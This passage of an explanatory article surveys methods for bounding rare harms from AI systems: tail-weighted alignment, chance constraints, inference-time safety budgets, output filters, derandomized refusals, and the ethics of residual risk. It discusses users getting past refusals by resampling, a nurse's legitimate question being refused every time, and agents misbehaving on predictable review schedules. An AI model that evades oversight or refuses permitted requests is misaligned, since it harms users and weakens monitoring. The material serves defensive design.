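Their theorem allows for the problem by guaranteeing only that the cost measure falls by at least κ minus the total across the places where the new model is worse. They report that this total typically approaches zero late in training. A developer who uses RAD should measure it, and requiring it to be zero would restore true dominance.

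Developers can focus on the tail by weighting the quantiles. RAD multiplies the gap at each quantile by w(q), and a weight of 10 on the worst 10% of quantiles and zero elsewhere gives its CVaR version. The same logical flaw remains within the tail. In the example, the weighted improvement is 18, which passes, even though the average cost of the worst 10% rises from 0 to 482. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct approach, risk-averse RLHF, which optimizes the average reward over the worst fraction of answers and so would count the bad 1% in full.

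The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several sets of weights. The safe share below comes from the cost model. For the HarmBench column, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers to harmful requests with Safe RLHF's and picked the less harmful answer. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench: better / worse than Safe RLHF | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
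|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% / 68.1% | Not reported here |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% | Lower |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% | Similar |
| RAD, one quantile only | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% | Lower |

With equal weights, RAD was no safer than Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from weighting the tail. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in its worst 10%, and it was somewhat less helpful. Exponential weights, which include every quantile but are largest for the worst ones, did almost as well without the loss of helpfulness. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead was smaller than the variation between its three training runs. The HarmBench results matter more than the 97%, because the cost model that produced the 97%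 was also used in training.

### Limiting how often things go wrong

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals on a few prompts while barely changing its average safety. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit the share of prompts where this happens. They collect 5,000 prompts with safe answers and measure how far fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of each answer. A prompt fails if the drop is more than 0.1, which means the safe answer has become more than about 10% less likely. At most 5% of the prompts may fail.

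Training can't easily follow a yes-or-no count, so they replace it with a sloping function. At the settings in their main experiments, the constraint simplifies to

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

Like the max(C, 0) constraint described earlier, this average limit gives no credit for improvements on other prompts. It also enforces the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases above a level d is at most the average divided by d, which here is 0.005/0.1 = 5%. At each step, the program makes the ordinary fine-tuning update, changing it only as much as needed to satisfy the constraint. The calculation is exact only if each step uses all the safety prompts. In practice each step uses a small batch, so violations can still occur.

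The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 3.5 4B gave harmful answers to 35.0% of the test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning to classify film reviews raised the rate to 54.6%, while the constrained version kept it at 34.0% and lost less than two points of accuracy on the task. On arithmetic, the constrained version kept the harm rate near 36%, but its accuracy was only 27%, compared with 63% for ordinary fine-tuning.

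For Llama 3.1 8B, the harm rate on the film-review task was 78.6% before fine-tuning and 77.6% after. The method preserves the starting model's level of safety, so a developer needs to start with a safe model.

A robot or software agent needs a limit on its whole run. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) requires the chance that a run's total cost exceeds a budget d to be at most δ, with later costs counting slightly less. Like the counting policy in the earlier left-or-right example, the policy keeps track of the remaining budget. The algorithm works backward from the end of the run to build a table of the chance of exceeding the budget from each situation.

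Suppose a robot has two steps left, and each step has a 10% chance of doing 1 unit of damage. At the last step, a robot with no budget left has a 10% chance of overspending, and one with 1 unit left has none. One step earlier, a robot with 1 unit left overspends only if both steps do damage:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%.

If the robot could switch to a slower mode with a 1% risk once its budget ran out, the result would be 0.1%. The table shows how much such a switch helps, without requiring a separate test of every complete policy.

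The algorithm has to estimate the 10% from samples, so it uses the worst value that the samples make plausible. It also rounds budgets down and costs up. It then returns the most rewarding policy whose risk is within δ on these pessimistic figures. If it finds none, it returns "UNRESOLVED".

Lu and Yi tested this on a simulated power network with a battery, where at most 15% of runs could exceed the overload budget. With 5,000 samples for each action in each state, all 60 trials found the best permitted policy. They compared it with a mixture of policies under a limit on average overload. By Markov's inequality, a strict enough average limit also guarantees the 15% limit. Even with perfect knowledge of the network, the best mixture under such a limit earned slightly less, by about 0.2%.

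The guarantee requires a finite list of situations, known costs, the ability to sample any action in any situation, and a program that can solve the planning problem. A chatbot fails the first condition in practice, because its situations are all the conversations it could have. A second version of the method doesn't need the list. It trains through trial and error, then checks the result on new runs. With one constraint and 95% confidence, its formula requires at least 18,400 runs to confirm a 1% limit and nearly two trillion to confirm a limit of one in a million. A developer could use the rule of three for this check instead, which would require only about three million runs with no violations to confirm the one-in-a-million limit.

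### A safety budget for each answer

InferenceGuard applies the idea of a running budget to a language model while it writes, without retraining it. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, start each answer with a budget d and subtract the cost of each new token. Leaving out a discount for later tokens, the remaining budget after t tokens is

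z = d − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ).

Harm scores can't be negative, so a harmless sentence can't offset a harmful one. An answer that exceeds the harm budget receives an infinite penalty, so a policy with any positive chance of exceeding the budget has an infinite expected penalty. A policy with a finite expected penalty, if one exists, must therefore stay within the budget with probability one.

The working program only approximates this because its penalty is large but finite. With a penalty of 1,000, a 0.1% chance of exceeding the budget adds an expected penalty of only 1, which a more helpful answer could outweigh. Ji's group proves that the approximation improves as the penalty grows.

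The program also searches for a good answer by writing several continuations at a time, dropping those that look unsafe and extending the best of the rest. A small network, the critic, can predict from the model's internal state whether the budget will last, and a partial answer counts as safe if the predicted chance is above 50%. If every continuation looks unsafe, the program tries again with different tokens. If they all still look unsafe after a fixed number of rounds, it continues with what it has.

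On a standard set of safety prompts, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within the budget, compared with 100% from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. In theory, the method should keep every answer within the budget, but nearly 9% of Alpaca's exceeded it. The theorem describes an ideal policy, and the search didn't always find one. If the 100% covers all 3,400 test prompts, Beaver's true failure rate could still be up to about 0.09%, by the rule of three.

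The "almost surely" guarantee also applies to a learned score. The cost model from Safe RLHF scores each token, and the researchers used the same model to measure the safety rate. If it assigns a fatal dose zero cost, the budget never falls, the user receives the answer, and the test counts it as safe. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise distinguishes the "gold reward" that people care about from the learned "proxy reward", which can be wrong. A developer can check for such errors by having people grade a sample of answers that finished with most of their budget left.

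A running budget can remove the need for a cost model. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copyright risk, limits how far a stronger model may depart from a safe reference model. The combined system draws each token from adjusted probabilities, and each step uses up budget equal to the largest increase in any token's log-probability over the reference model's. With a total budget of K, the combined system can't be more than exp(K) times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer. The same limit applies to any group of answers, including the group of all harmful ones. If the reference model had a harm rate of one in ten million and exp(K) were 100, the combined system's rate would be at most one in 100,000, whether or not anyone could recognize the harmful answers. The developer would still have to establish the reference model's rate, and a small K leaves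 little of the stronger model's ability.

Applying a safety method during generation doesn't by itself strengthen its guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* subtracts a multiple of the cost from each answer's reward score, but it targets only the average cost. Even this interpretation holds only when the program chooses among complete answers. When it applies the score token by token, the paper calls the method a heuristic.

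### Filtering the output

The output filter, the second check described earlier, can run while the answer is still being written. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a version that splits the answer into claims and checks each one with a guardrail model. If the guardrail's confidence that a claim is acceptable is too low, the program goes back and tries again. Checking claims separately could still miss an answer whose steps are harmless individually but dangerous together.

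Suppose a model has a harm rate of one in 10,000 and the filter catches 99% of harmful answers. If the filter's misses have nothing to do with the model's failures, the remaining rate is

1/10,000 × 1% = one in a million.

The 1% has to be the share of this model's harmful answers that the filter misses. A catch rate measured on other harmful text can be badly misleading. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful before safety training, and that 99% of the harmful ones are blunt instructions while the rest hide the same instructions in a story. The filter catches every blunt answer and misses every story, so its catch rate is 99%. Safety training then eliminates the blunt answers and leaves the stories, which cuts the harm rate from 1% to one in 10,000. Each safeguard alone stops 99% of the original harm, but the two together also stop only 99%, because both miss the stories.

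| Share of the model's harmful answers that the filter misses | Remaining harm rate | Harmful answers in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The filter and the cost model are likely to miss the same answers if they learned from the same labelled examples. Shared misses are also likely if the developer trains the AI model against the filter's scores, since training then removes the answers the filter would have caught. A developer should therefore build the filter from different data and keep it out of training.

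To measure the overlap, the developer needs harmful answers from the trained model. If the filter catches all 300 in a sample of 300 harmful answers, its miss rate is below 1% by the rule of three. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, finding 300 takes about three million draws, or fewer with importance sampling. People or an independent judge must identify the harmful answers, because a search that relied on the filter would leave out the ones it misses.

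Filters also block good answers. If this one wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will block about 100,000 of them in 10 million, compared with at most 990 harmful ones. A service could show fewer refusals by drawing a new answer whenever the filter blocks one. That is reasonable for a request that is nearly always safe, but risky for one that always produces harm. Even if the filter's misses are random, ten draws raise the chance that a harmful answer gets through from 1% to about 10%, just as if the user had submitted the request ten times. The service should allow at most one or two new draws, then give a fixed refusal.

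## Deciding whether to remove the randomness

A spam filter might stop each spam message with 99% probability, making a new random choice each time. A spammer who sends the same message 100 times would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one copy through.

The filter comes from *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019). The paper studies derandomization, which means replacing a randomized policy with a fixed one that gives the same output for the same input. A fixed filter treats all 100 copies alike, is easier to debug, and can't give the same person two different results for the same request.

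Fixed policies also take far fewer samples to test on any one request. If the output never changes, one sample is enough, instead of the three million needed to show that a randomized model's harm rate is below one in a million. The tester can use the remaining samples to test other requests. This assumes that engineers have also removed the small rounding differences that remain at temperature zero.

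The drawback is that every request that used to fail occasionally must now fail either always or never. The method of derandomization determines which.

### Thresholding and hashing

Let f(x) be the probability that the randomized filter blocks message x. Thresholding blocks the message if f(x) is above 50% and otherwise lets it through. A spam message with f(x) = 99% never gets through, however many copies the spammer sends.

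Thresholding works well when the randomized system's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and badly when they are close to even. If f(x) = 0.51 for every message, the thresholded filter blocks everything, while the original let 49% through. Mixtures of policies can have the same problem. Suppose a mixture follows policy A, which never causes harm, in 49% of conversations. In the other 51% it follows policy B, which causes harm 10% of the time. Always following policy B, the likelier one, would raise the harm rate from 5.1% to 10%.

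Thresholding a randomized system can at most double its error rate. The thresholded system gets a request wrong only if the randomized system got it wrong at least half the time. By Markov's inequality, the share of such requests is at most twice the randomized system's average error rate. A randomized filter that makes the wrong decision 1% of the time therefore becomes a fixed one that is wrong between 0% and 2% of the time.

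Hashing keeps the averages closer to those of the original randomized filter. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. The fixed filter scales this number to lie between 0 and 1, and blocks the message if the result is no higher than f(x). If f(x) = 0.51, the filter always blocks a message whose scaled hash is 0.37 and always allows one whose scaled hash is 0.80. Over many different messages with f(x) = 0.51, it blocks about 51%, as the randomized filter did.

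Hashing can't match the original if one request is both very common and very uncertain. Cotter and colleagues prove a lower bound for every fixed system. On at least one measure of performance, the gap between the fixed and randomized systems is at least

(the request's share of traffic) × (the probability of the less likely decision).

For example, suppose 20% of the messages to a shop's chatbot are exactly "cancel my order", and a randomized router sends 30% of these to a human employee. Cancellations sent to a human then make up 6% of all messages (20% × 30%). A fixed router has to send all of them or none, so that figure becomes 20% or 0%. The closer option, 0%, is still off by 6 percentage points.

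The problem shrinks when traffic is more varied. If the chatbot received a million different, equally common messages, each with a 30% chance of going to a human, a hashed router would typically miss the 30% target by about 0.05 percentage points. With 100 different messages, it would typically miss by 4.6 percentage points.

Cotter's group compared the methods on six datasets, with tasks such as predicting who would pass the bar exam. The randomized classifiers had to give similar results for two groups of people. In the main test, hashing closely matched the randomized classifiers' performance, while thresholding did poorly on three of the six datasets.

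### Small changes to the input

Hashing stops a spammer who sends 100 identical copies, but Cotter and colleagues warn that a spammer who varies the spacing can still get through. Each variant has its own hash, so there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 100 variants gets through. The spammer may even be better off than without hashing, because a variant that gets through once will get through every time.

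Thresholding is less vulnerable to this attack, because the spammer would have to lower f(x) from 99% to 50% or below, and an extra space probably changes it very little.

A filter that treats near-identical messages differently can also be unfair. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can treat similar cases almost as unevenly as a coin flip would. For example, if a randomized system would approve one loan applicant with probability 50% and a nearly identical one with probability 52%, hashing gives them different results about half the time.

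Wu and colleagues also analyze a simpler method, which draws one random threshold at the start and uses it for everyone. The two applicants then get different results only if the threshold falls between 50% and 52%, which has a 2% chance of happening. But this method can badly distort the averages. If every applicant had f(x) = 0.51, the system would have a 51% chance of approving everyone and a 49% chance of approving no one. Choosing one policy at random for a whole deployment has the same problem.

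A compromise is to group similar inputs and give each group its own threshold. Wu's group does this with locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar inputs the same hash. Larger groups offer more protection against small changes to the input but follow the original averages less closely. The developer also has to decide what counts as similar. Messages that differ only in spacing clearly belong together in a spam filter, but a chatbot's developer might want to treat "How much of this medicine is dangerous?" and "How much of this medicine is safe?" differently, even though they share most of their words.

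A developer can also run the randomized system under several fixed seeds and take a majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) recommends this for classifiers under attack, partly because critical decisions need consistent output. Suppose the system makes the wrong decision on 10% of draws for an input. With 25 independently chosen seeds, the chance that the majority is wrong is about one in six million. If an attacker can choose among 1,000 variants of that input, each with the same 10% error rate, the chance that any of them produces a wrong majority is still at most about one in 6,000. However, if the system is usually wrong about a variant, adding votes makes the wrong decision more likely. Each decision also takes 25 runs instead of one.

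### Fixed policies for a series of decisions

The best fixed policy is much harder to find than the best randomized one because the many decisions a robot makes in a run share one safety budget.

Suppose a delivery robot does three jobs a day and can do each one carefully or quickly. Doing a job quickly earns extra money but causes damage, and the average damage must be at most 10 units a day.

| Job done quickly | Extra earnings | Damage |
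|---|---|---|
| A | $66 | 6 units |
| B | $50 | 5 units |
| C | $50 | 5 units |

A randomized policy can start with the job that earns the most per unit of damage. It always does A quickly, which leaves 4 units of the budget, so it does B quickly on 80% of days. The average extra earnings are $66 + 0.8 × $50 = $106. A fixed policy can't do B quickly 80% of the time. It could do only A quickly and earn an extra $66, but doing B and C quickly instead earns $100. We found this by comparing combinations of jobs, and 50 jobs would have about a quadrillion combinations. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, because it resembles choosing which objects to fit in a bag.

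The fixed policy earns $6 less, but it never does more than 10 units of damage. The randomized policy does 11 units on four days out of five.

McMahan's 2024 method finds a fixed policy that stays within the damage limit and earns nearly as much as the best one. It starts from an earnings target and calculates the least damage a policy can do while meeting it. The method rounds the earnings targets to keep the number of combinations manageable. Rounding can slightly lower the policy's earnings, but it can't make the policy exceed the damage limit. The method also handles an almost-sure limit, or a limit on the running total at every step.

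The calculation can be slow, despite the "polynomial time" in the paper's title. In the paper's main guarantee, doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound on computing time by 128, and doubling the number of possible situations multiplies it by 32. The method also handles only one limit at a time and can't handle chance constraints. With a chance constraint, or with two or more limits of the other kinds, just finding a fixed policy that complies is NP-hard.

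A later method, from McMahan's (2025) *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gets around this by letting the policy exceed each limit by up to a chosen amount ε. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best compliant one. The method handles chance constraints and combinations of different kinds of limits, such as a vehicle's firm limit on fuel, average limit on emissions and chance constraint on wear. McMahan proves that no fast method can give a better general guarantee unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

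A developer can tighten the limits by ε beforehand, so that a policy that exceeds the tightened limits by ε still meets the original ones. This is easy if the permitted risk is 15% and ε is 0.1%. If the permitted risk is one in a million, ε has to be smaller than that, and the calculation takes longer.

### Training with noise and switching it off

These methods need a complete model of the environment. A robot that learns by trial and error needs some randomness in training, because it has to try different actions to find out which work. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a policy with added noise and switch the noise off before deployment. The noise can change each action separately, or change the policy's parameters once at the start of each run.

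They prove that switching off the noise changes the average reward and each average cost by at most

L × σ × √d,

where σ is the noise level and d is the number of quantities that receive noise. L measures how sharply the averages respond to changes in the policy. With L = 2, σ = 0.05 and d = 4, the change is at most 0.2. If the average damage must stay below 5 units, the developer can train the noisy policy to stay below 4.8.

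Using less noise in training makes the change at deployment smaller, but it also makes learning harder. Halving the noise level σ quadruples the bound on the variance of the estimates that guide training. Training a fixed policy directly would avoid the change at deployment, but Montenegro and colleagues report that the guarantee for one such method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error would therefore multiply the number of samples by about 262,000.

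The bound assumes that small changes in the policy have small effects on the averages. This is reasonable for a robot arm that moves a millimeter too far through empty space, but much less so for a vehicle at the edge of a dock. It also doesn't fit a language model choosing between refusing and complying, where a tiny change in the scores can reverse the result. If the noise were in the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model, √d alone would be about 89,000, so the bound would be almost uninformative. Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only average costs.

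### Fixing only the refusal

A chatbot developer may want firm refusals and varied stories from the same model. Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues published in 2026, removes the randomness from refusals and keeps it for other answers:

1. The model starts an answer with greedy decoding.
2. After each token, a program compares the text with a list of known refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry, but I".
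3. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the program discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text keeps matching, the model finishes the greedy refusal and the user receives it.

The researchers tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding would have given. The gate raised this to 98.3%, recovering about four-fifths of the lost refusals. It added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests the model answered, because a few tokens are usually enough to rule out a refusal. Generating a complete greedy answer first would nearly double the response time.

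The gate helps more against a user who asks repeatedly. When the researchers drew ten answers to each prompt that greedy decoding refused, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, depending on the model. The gate lowered that range to 1.5% to 11.9%, so a user with ten attempts could still get past some refusals.

Many of the remaining failures occur because the list of openings is incomplete. For Qwen2.5, the gate missed 20.3% of the greedy refusals and sampled new answers instead. About a fifth of those answers were not refusals, so the model lost about 4% of its refusals overall. For Llama 3.1, the gate missed only 2.5% of the refusals, but 40% of the new answers were not refusals. A longer list would help both models, though each missed refusal is more dangerous with Llama.

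The gate makes refusals deterministic, but not decisions to comply. Suppose a model would comply with one harmful request on 49% of draws and another on 51%, and that greedy decoding always takes the likelier option. Greedy decoding would never comply with the first request and always comply with the second. The gate would also never comply with the first, but it would sample an answer to the second and comply 51% of the time. In this simple case, the gate can lower the chance of a harmful answer but never raise it.

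It also makes mistaken refusals permanent. Suppose a nurse asks a legitimate question that the model refuses on 51% of draws. The nurse could probably get an answer within two or three attempts with ordinary sampling, but with the gate the model would refuse every time. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every greedy refusal as worth keeping, whether or not the request is harmful.

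### When a fixed failure is worse

Removing randomness can make a failure easier to exploit. Suppose someone posts a prompt online that gets a harmful answer from a chatbot, and 1,000 people copy it. If a fixed chatbot fails on that prompt, all 1,000 get a harmful answer. If a randomized chatbot fails on it 2% of the time, about 20 of them get one on their first attempt. The randomness stops most casual users, who try once and give up, but it does little against determined users, who have an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts.

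The developer also benefits from a fixed failure, because engineers can reproduce it exactly and confirm that a repair works. Fixed failures are therefore most dangerous when the developer is slow to hear about them or can't update the system. For example, someone who downloads an open model can keep using a prompt that triggers a failure indefinitely.

A deterministic policy can also fail the same innocent people every time. If a deterministic medical chatbot misinterprets a phrase from a regional dialect, everyone who uses that phrase gets the wrong advice, and asking again in the same words doesn't help. A randomized chatbot with the same average error rate might give some of them a correct answer on the second attempt, but they would have to notice that the first answer was wrong.

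A service could avoid some of these problems by deriving the seed from the user's account and the text of the request. A user who repeated a prompt would always get the same answer, but a prompt that worked for one user would usually fail for another. This method wouldn't stop a user who rewords the request many times, since each new wording would get a new draw.

### Inspections and attacks

Randomness is most useful when an adversary would otherwise know what to expect. Suppose a company can review only 10% of the actions its AI agents take. If it reviews every tenth action, someone who knows the schedule can make an agent misbehave on the other nine without being caught. If it picks actions at random, each harmful action has a 10% chance of being reviewed, and after 20 of them there is an 88% chance that the company has reviewed at least one.

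Repetition helps the defender here, because the company needs to catch only one harmful action. With the spam filter, it helps the spammer, who needs to get only one message through. A developer can often decide whether to randomize by asking which side needs to get lucky only once.

Researchers have also studied randomness as a defense for image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued that some randomized classifier can outperform any fixed one. In their test on a standard set of small images, a randomized classifier labeled 55% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a fixed classifier trained in the usual way on attacked images.

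*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes recent findings that existing defenses that pick one of several classifiers at random were more vulnerable than their creators had claimed.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) explains when choosing randomly between classifiers helps. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but no single change to the picture fools both. If the attacker must choose a change before the system flips a coin to pick the classifier, the attack succeeds only half the time. The researchers compare this to matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to guess the other's choice.

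In their example, two simple classifiers each have a 1/3 chance of error under attack, and no other classifier of that type does better. On one point, which accounts for 1/6 of the data, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. Flipping a coin halves the attacker's success there, so the overall risk falls to

1/3 − (1/6 × 1/2) = 1/4.

However, the same paper proves that when there are only two labels, for any randomized classifier there is a fixed one that does at least as well. The proof treats the randomized classifier as a fixed one with a random threshold. The attacker's best change is the same for every threshold: the one that most increases the probability of the wrong label. The randomized classifier's risk is therefore the average of the fixed classifiers' risks, and at least one of them must be no worse than the average. For a mixture of several classifiers,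 this fixed classifier takes a weighted vote among them, so it may be more complicated than any of them.

An output filter that either blocks an answer or lets it through has two labels, so the result applies to it. The result implies that the filter doesn't need randomness to reach the best possible accuracy under this kind of attack, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right fixed filter. It also concerns average accuracy, and the paper sets aside attackers who make many independent attempts and need only one success. Against them, the coin flip in the example would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in five attempts.

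With more than two labels, however, the best randomized classifier can have a significantly lower risk than any fixed one, as Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) showed by constructing such cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. A system that sorts requests into many categories could therefore benefit from randomness, but only if attackers can't keep retrying.

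### Lotteries and varied answers

A random choice can be fairer than a fixed one. Suppose a clinic has 50 places and 100 equally deserving patients. A lottery gives each patient a 50% chance. Thresholding can't separate them, so it would accept everyone or no one. Hashing their names would fill about 50 places, but the same people would lose every time they applied. In three yearly lotteries, each patient would have an 87.5% chance of winning at least once. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery's outcome as fair, even when they lose, if they consider the mechanism fair. They also credit a colleague, Nathan Srebro, with pointing out that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one isn't necessarily an improvement.

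Even in a fair lottery, the clinic should draw only once for each patient and record the result, so that nobody can improve their chances by submitting the form 20 times. If the clinic publishes the seed and the method after the draw, patients can check the result.

Varied answers also have practical value. A writer who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and a user who dislikes an answer may want another. Randomness can improve accuracy too. A method called self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and picks the most common one. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is independently correct 70% of the time, a majority of five is correct about 84% of the time. Greedy decoding would give the same answer all five times, so taking a majority wouldn't help.

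### Where "fix the decision, sample the wording" fails

Refusal-gated decoding suggests making a chatbot's decision whether to answer deterministic while letting the wording vary. This works well when the only dangerous choice is whether to answer at all, but it fails when the model is right to answer and the danger lies in the details of what it says.

Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The model should answer, and its greedy answer gives the right number, but a sampled answer could add a zero. The model answers in both cases, so a gate that checks only for refusals would let the dangerous answer through.

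Howard and colleagues measured how often sampling produced harmful answers to prompts that had received a harmless answer, not a refusal, under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the sampled answers were harmful, depending on the model. The researchers consider this a low risk, but at these rates a million answers to similar prompts would include 7,200 to 14,000 harmful ones. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because the prompts came from safety tests. A panel of three AI judges labeled the answers, and some labels may be wrong.

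The rule needs to cover every detail that could cause serious harm. A medical chatbot could copy the dose from a checked table and let the model vary only the sentences around it. A second check could then confirm that the dose in the finished answer matches the table. A coding agent can vary how it explains its plan, but the developer should keep its commands fixed or check them, since one wrong character can delete the wrong folder.

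The rule can also make a bad decision permanent, as with the harmful request that the model complied with on 51% of draws. Developers should make a decision to answer permanent only after testing has shown that answering is safe. Until then, they can make just the refusals permanent, as the gate does.

### A decision table

The decision usually depends on whether the harm is reversible, whether people can try repeatedly, whether they can vary the input, and whether varied output is useful. If the harm is irreversible and people can retry, the developer should remove the randomness from whatever could cause it. If people can also vary the input, the system also has to treat similar inputs consistently.

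| System | Reversible harm? | Repeated attempts? | Varied inputs? | Useful variety? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing on harmless subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep sampling |
| Spam filter | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Use a threshold and test small variations |
| Chatbot asked about overdoses | No | Yes | Yes | In the wording only | Fix refusals and doses, and check the finished answer |
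| Agent that can delete backups | No | Yes | Yes | No | Block the action in software |
| Warehouse robot on a set route | Sometimes | Rarely | A little | No | Train with noise, then deploy a fixed policy |
| Lottery for clinic places | Partly | No, one entry each | No | No, but chance is fair | Draw once and record the result |
| Review of an agent's actions | Depends on the action | Yes | Yes | Yes, to stay unpredictable | Choose actions at random and keep the seed secret |

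A developer who removes the randomness has to test the system again, because the old harm rates no longer apply. For example, suppose a chatbot answered each of 1,000 test requests harmfully 1% of the time. With greedy decoding, it might answer all 1,000 safely, or it might fail on a few every time. The tester should check each request once and also try many small variations, including variations of the requests that passed.

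## Deciding who answers for a harm that came by chance

Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot, measures one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations, and releases it to a million people who each have one conversation. It can expect about ten harmful answers. For simplicity, assume each one seriously injures the person who reads it. The developer couldn't have predicted who would be injured, but it should have expected that someone would be, since the chance of no harmful answers was about one in 22,000.

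The developer may have wronged the ten, all million, or nobody. Which of these is true affects what it should have told its users, whom it should compensate, and which records it should keep.

### Judging the release by its prospects

Philosophers call a judgment ex ante if it rests on what people could expect beforehand, and ex post if it rests on how things turn out. The distinction matters most in contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. It holds that an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that allowed it. Each person objects on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave harm to one.

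Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended an ex ante version of contractualism. Before the release, each of the million people could expect useful medical advice, with the same one in 100,000 chance of injury. On this view, if that gamble was good for each of them, nobody could reasonably object, and the developer wronged no one. A vaccine with a rare side effect is acceptable for the same reason.

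Critics reply that good odds beforehand could excuse almost anything. A company might pick ten users by lottery and run dangerous experiments on them for everyone else's benefit, and before the lottery each user might stand to gain on average. Frick answers with a "decomposition test", which requires each step of a procedure to be justifiable when someone takes it. The company's scheme fails this test because, after the lottery, it couldn't justify the experiments to the ten people it had picked.

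Some randomized AI systems fail this test too. In the earlier mixture that picked a policy once per user, everyone faced a 0.1% risk per conversation before the pick. Afterward, the company can tell from the service's records which 100 people face a hundred times that risk, and it has to justify leaving them at that risk. Output filters raise a similar problem. Once a harmful answer has been drawn but not yet displayed, a particular person is about to read it. If a quick, easy check would catch it, the developer can't excuse skipping the check by citing the odds before the draw.

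The estimate of a person's risk also depends on how closely the developer looks. The ten injuries might all fall on 1,000 speakers of a regional dialect, whom the chatbot misunderstands 1% of the time. The average is still one in 100,000, but these people face 1,000 times that risk and could reasonably object. Their risk is the same even if the developer never tested the dialect and can say it didn't know.

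Some people bear a risk from the chatbot without using it. It might falsely accuse them of a crime, or help a user plan an attack on them. The gamble's benefit to users does nothing to justify it to these people.

### Judging it by its outcome

The ex post version, which Scanlon originally defended, compares "the foreseeable distribution of outcomes across individuals", a phrase that Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* quotes from Frick. The developer foresaw that about ten people would suffer serious injuries while the rest got somewhat better information. Each of the ten loses more from the release than anyone else would lose without the chatbot, so the ten can reject the release even though nobody knew in advance who they would be.

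This reasoning seems to forbid driving and vaccination too, because each will almost certainly kill someone if enough people take part. Its defenders can discount each injury by its improbability, but that brings their view close to the ex ante view. A better reply is to ask who would suffer without the release. If 50 people would have been harmed as seriously without the medical advice, their complaints are as strong as those of the ten, and Scanlon argued that we can decide between equally strong claims by counting the people on each side. This defense would not work for a story-writing app that injured ten people.

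In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska argues that people known to exist should take priority over possible victims, even when the expected losses are equal. Suppose an engineer has one hour either to warn a user who has just received a dangerous dose or to fix a bug that would probably injure one future user. Zameska's argument favors the warning. That is a good reason to have an incident team, but not to neglect testing, because the future user will be just as real when they get the bad answer.

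### Moral luck

Suppose two developers run identical tests and release identical chatbots to 100,000 people each, and each expects one injury. The first developer has no injuries, which had a 37% chance. The second has three, and the chance of three or more was 8%. Both made the same choice with the same information, but only the second will face distressed families and lawsuits.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel observed that people reject blame for things outside a person's control, but still blame a driver who neglected his brakes far more if a child happens to run into the road. He thought both attitudes were hard to give up. Williams considered a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a regret that a bystander doesn't, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him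 if he shrugged off the death.

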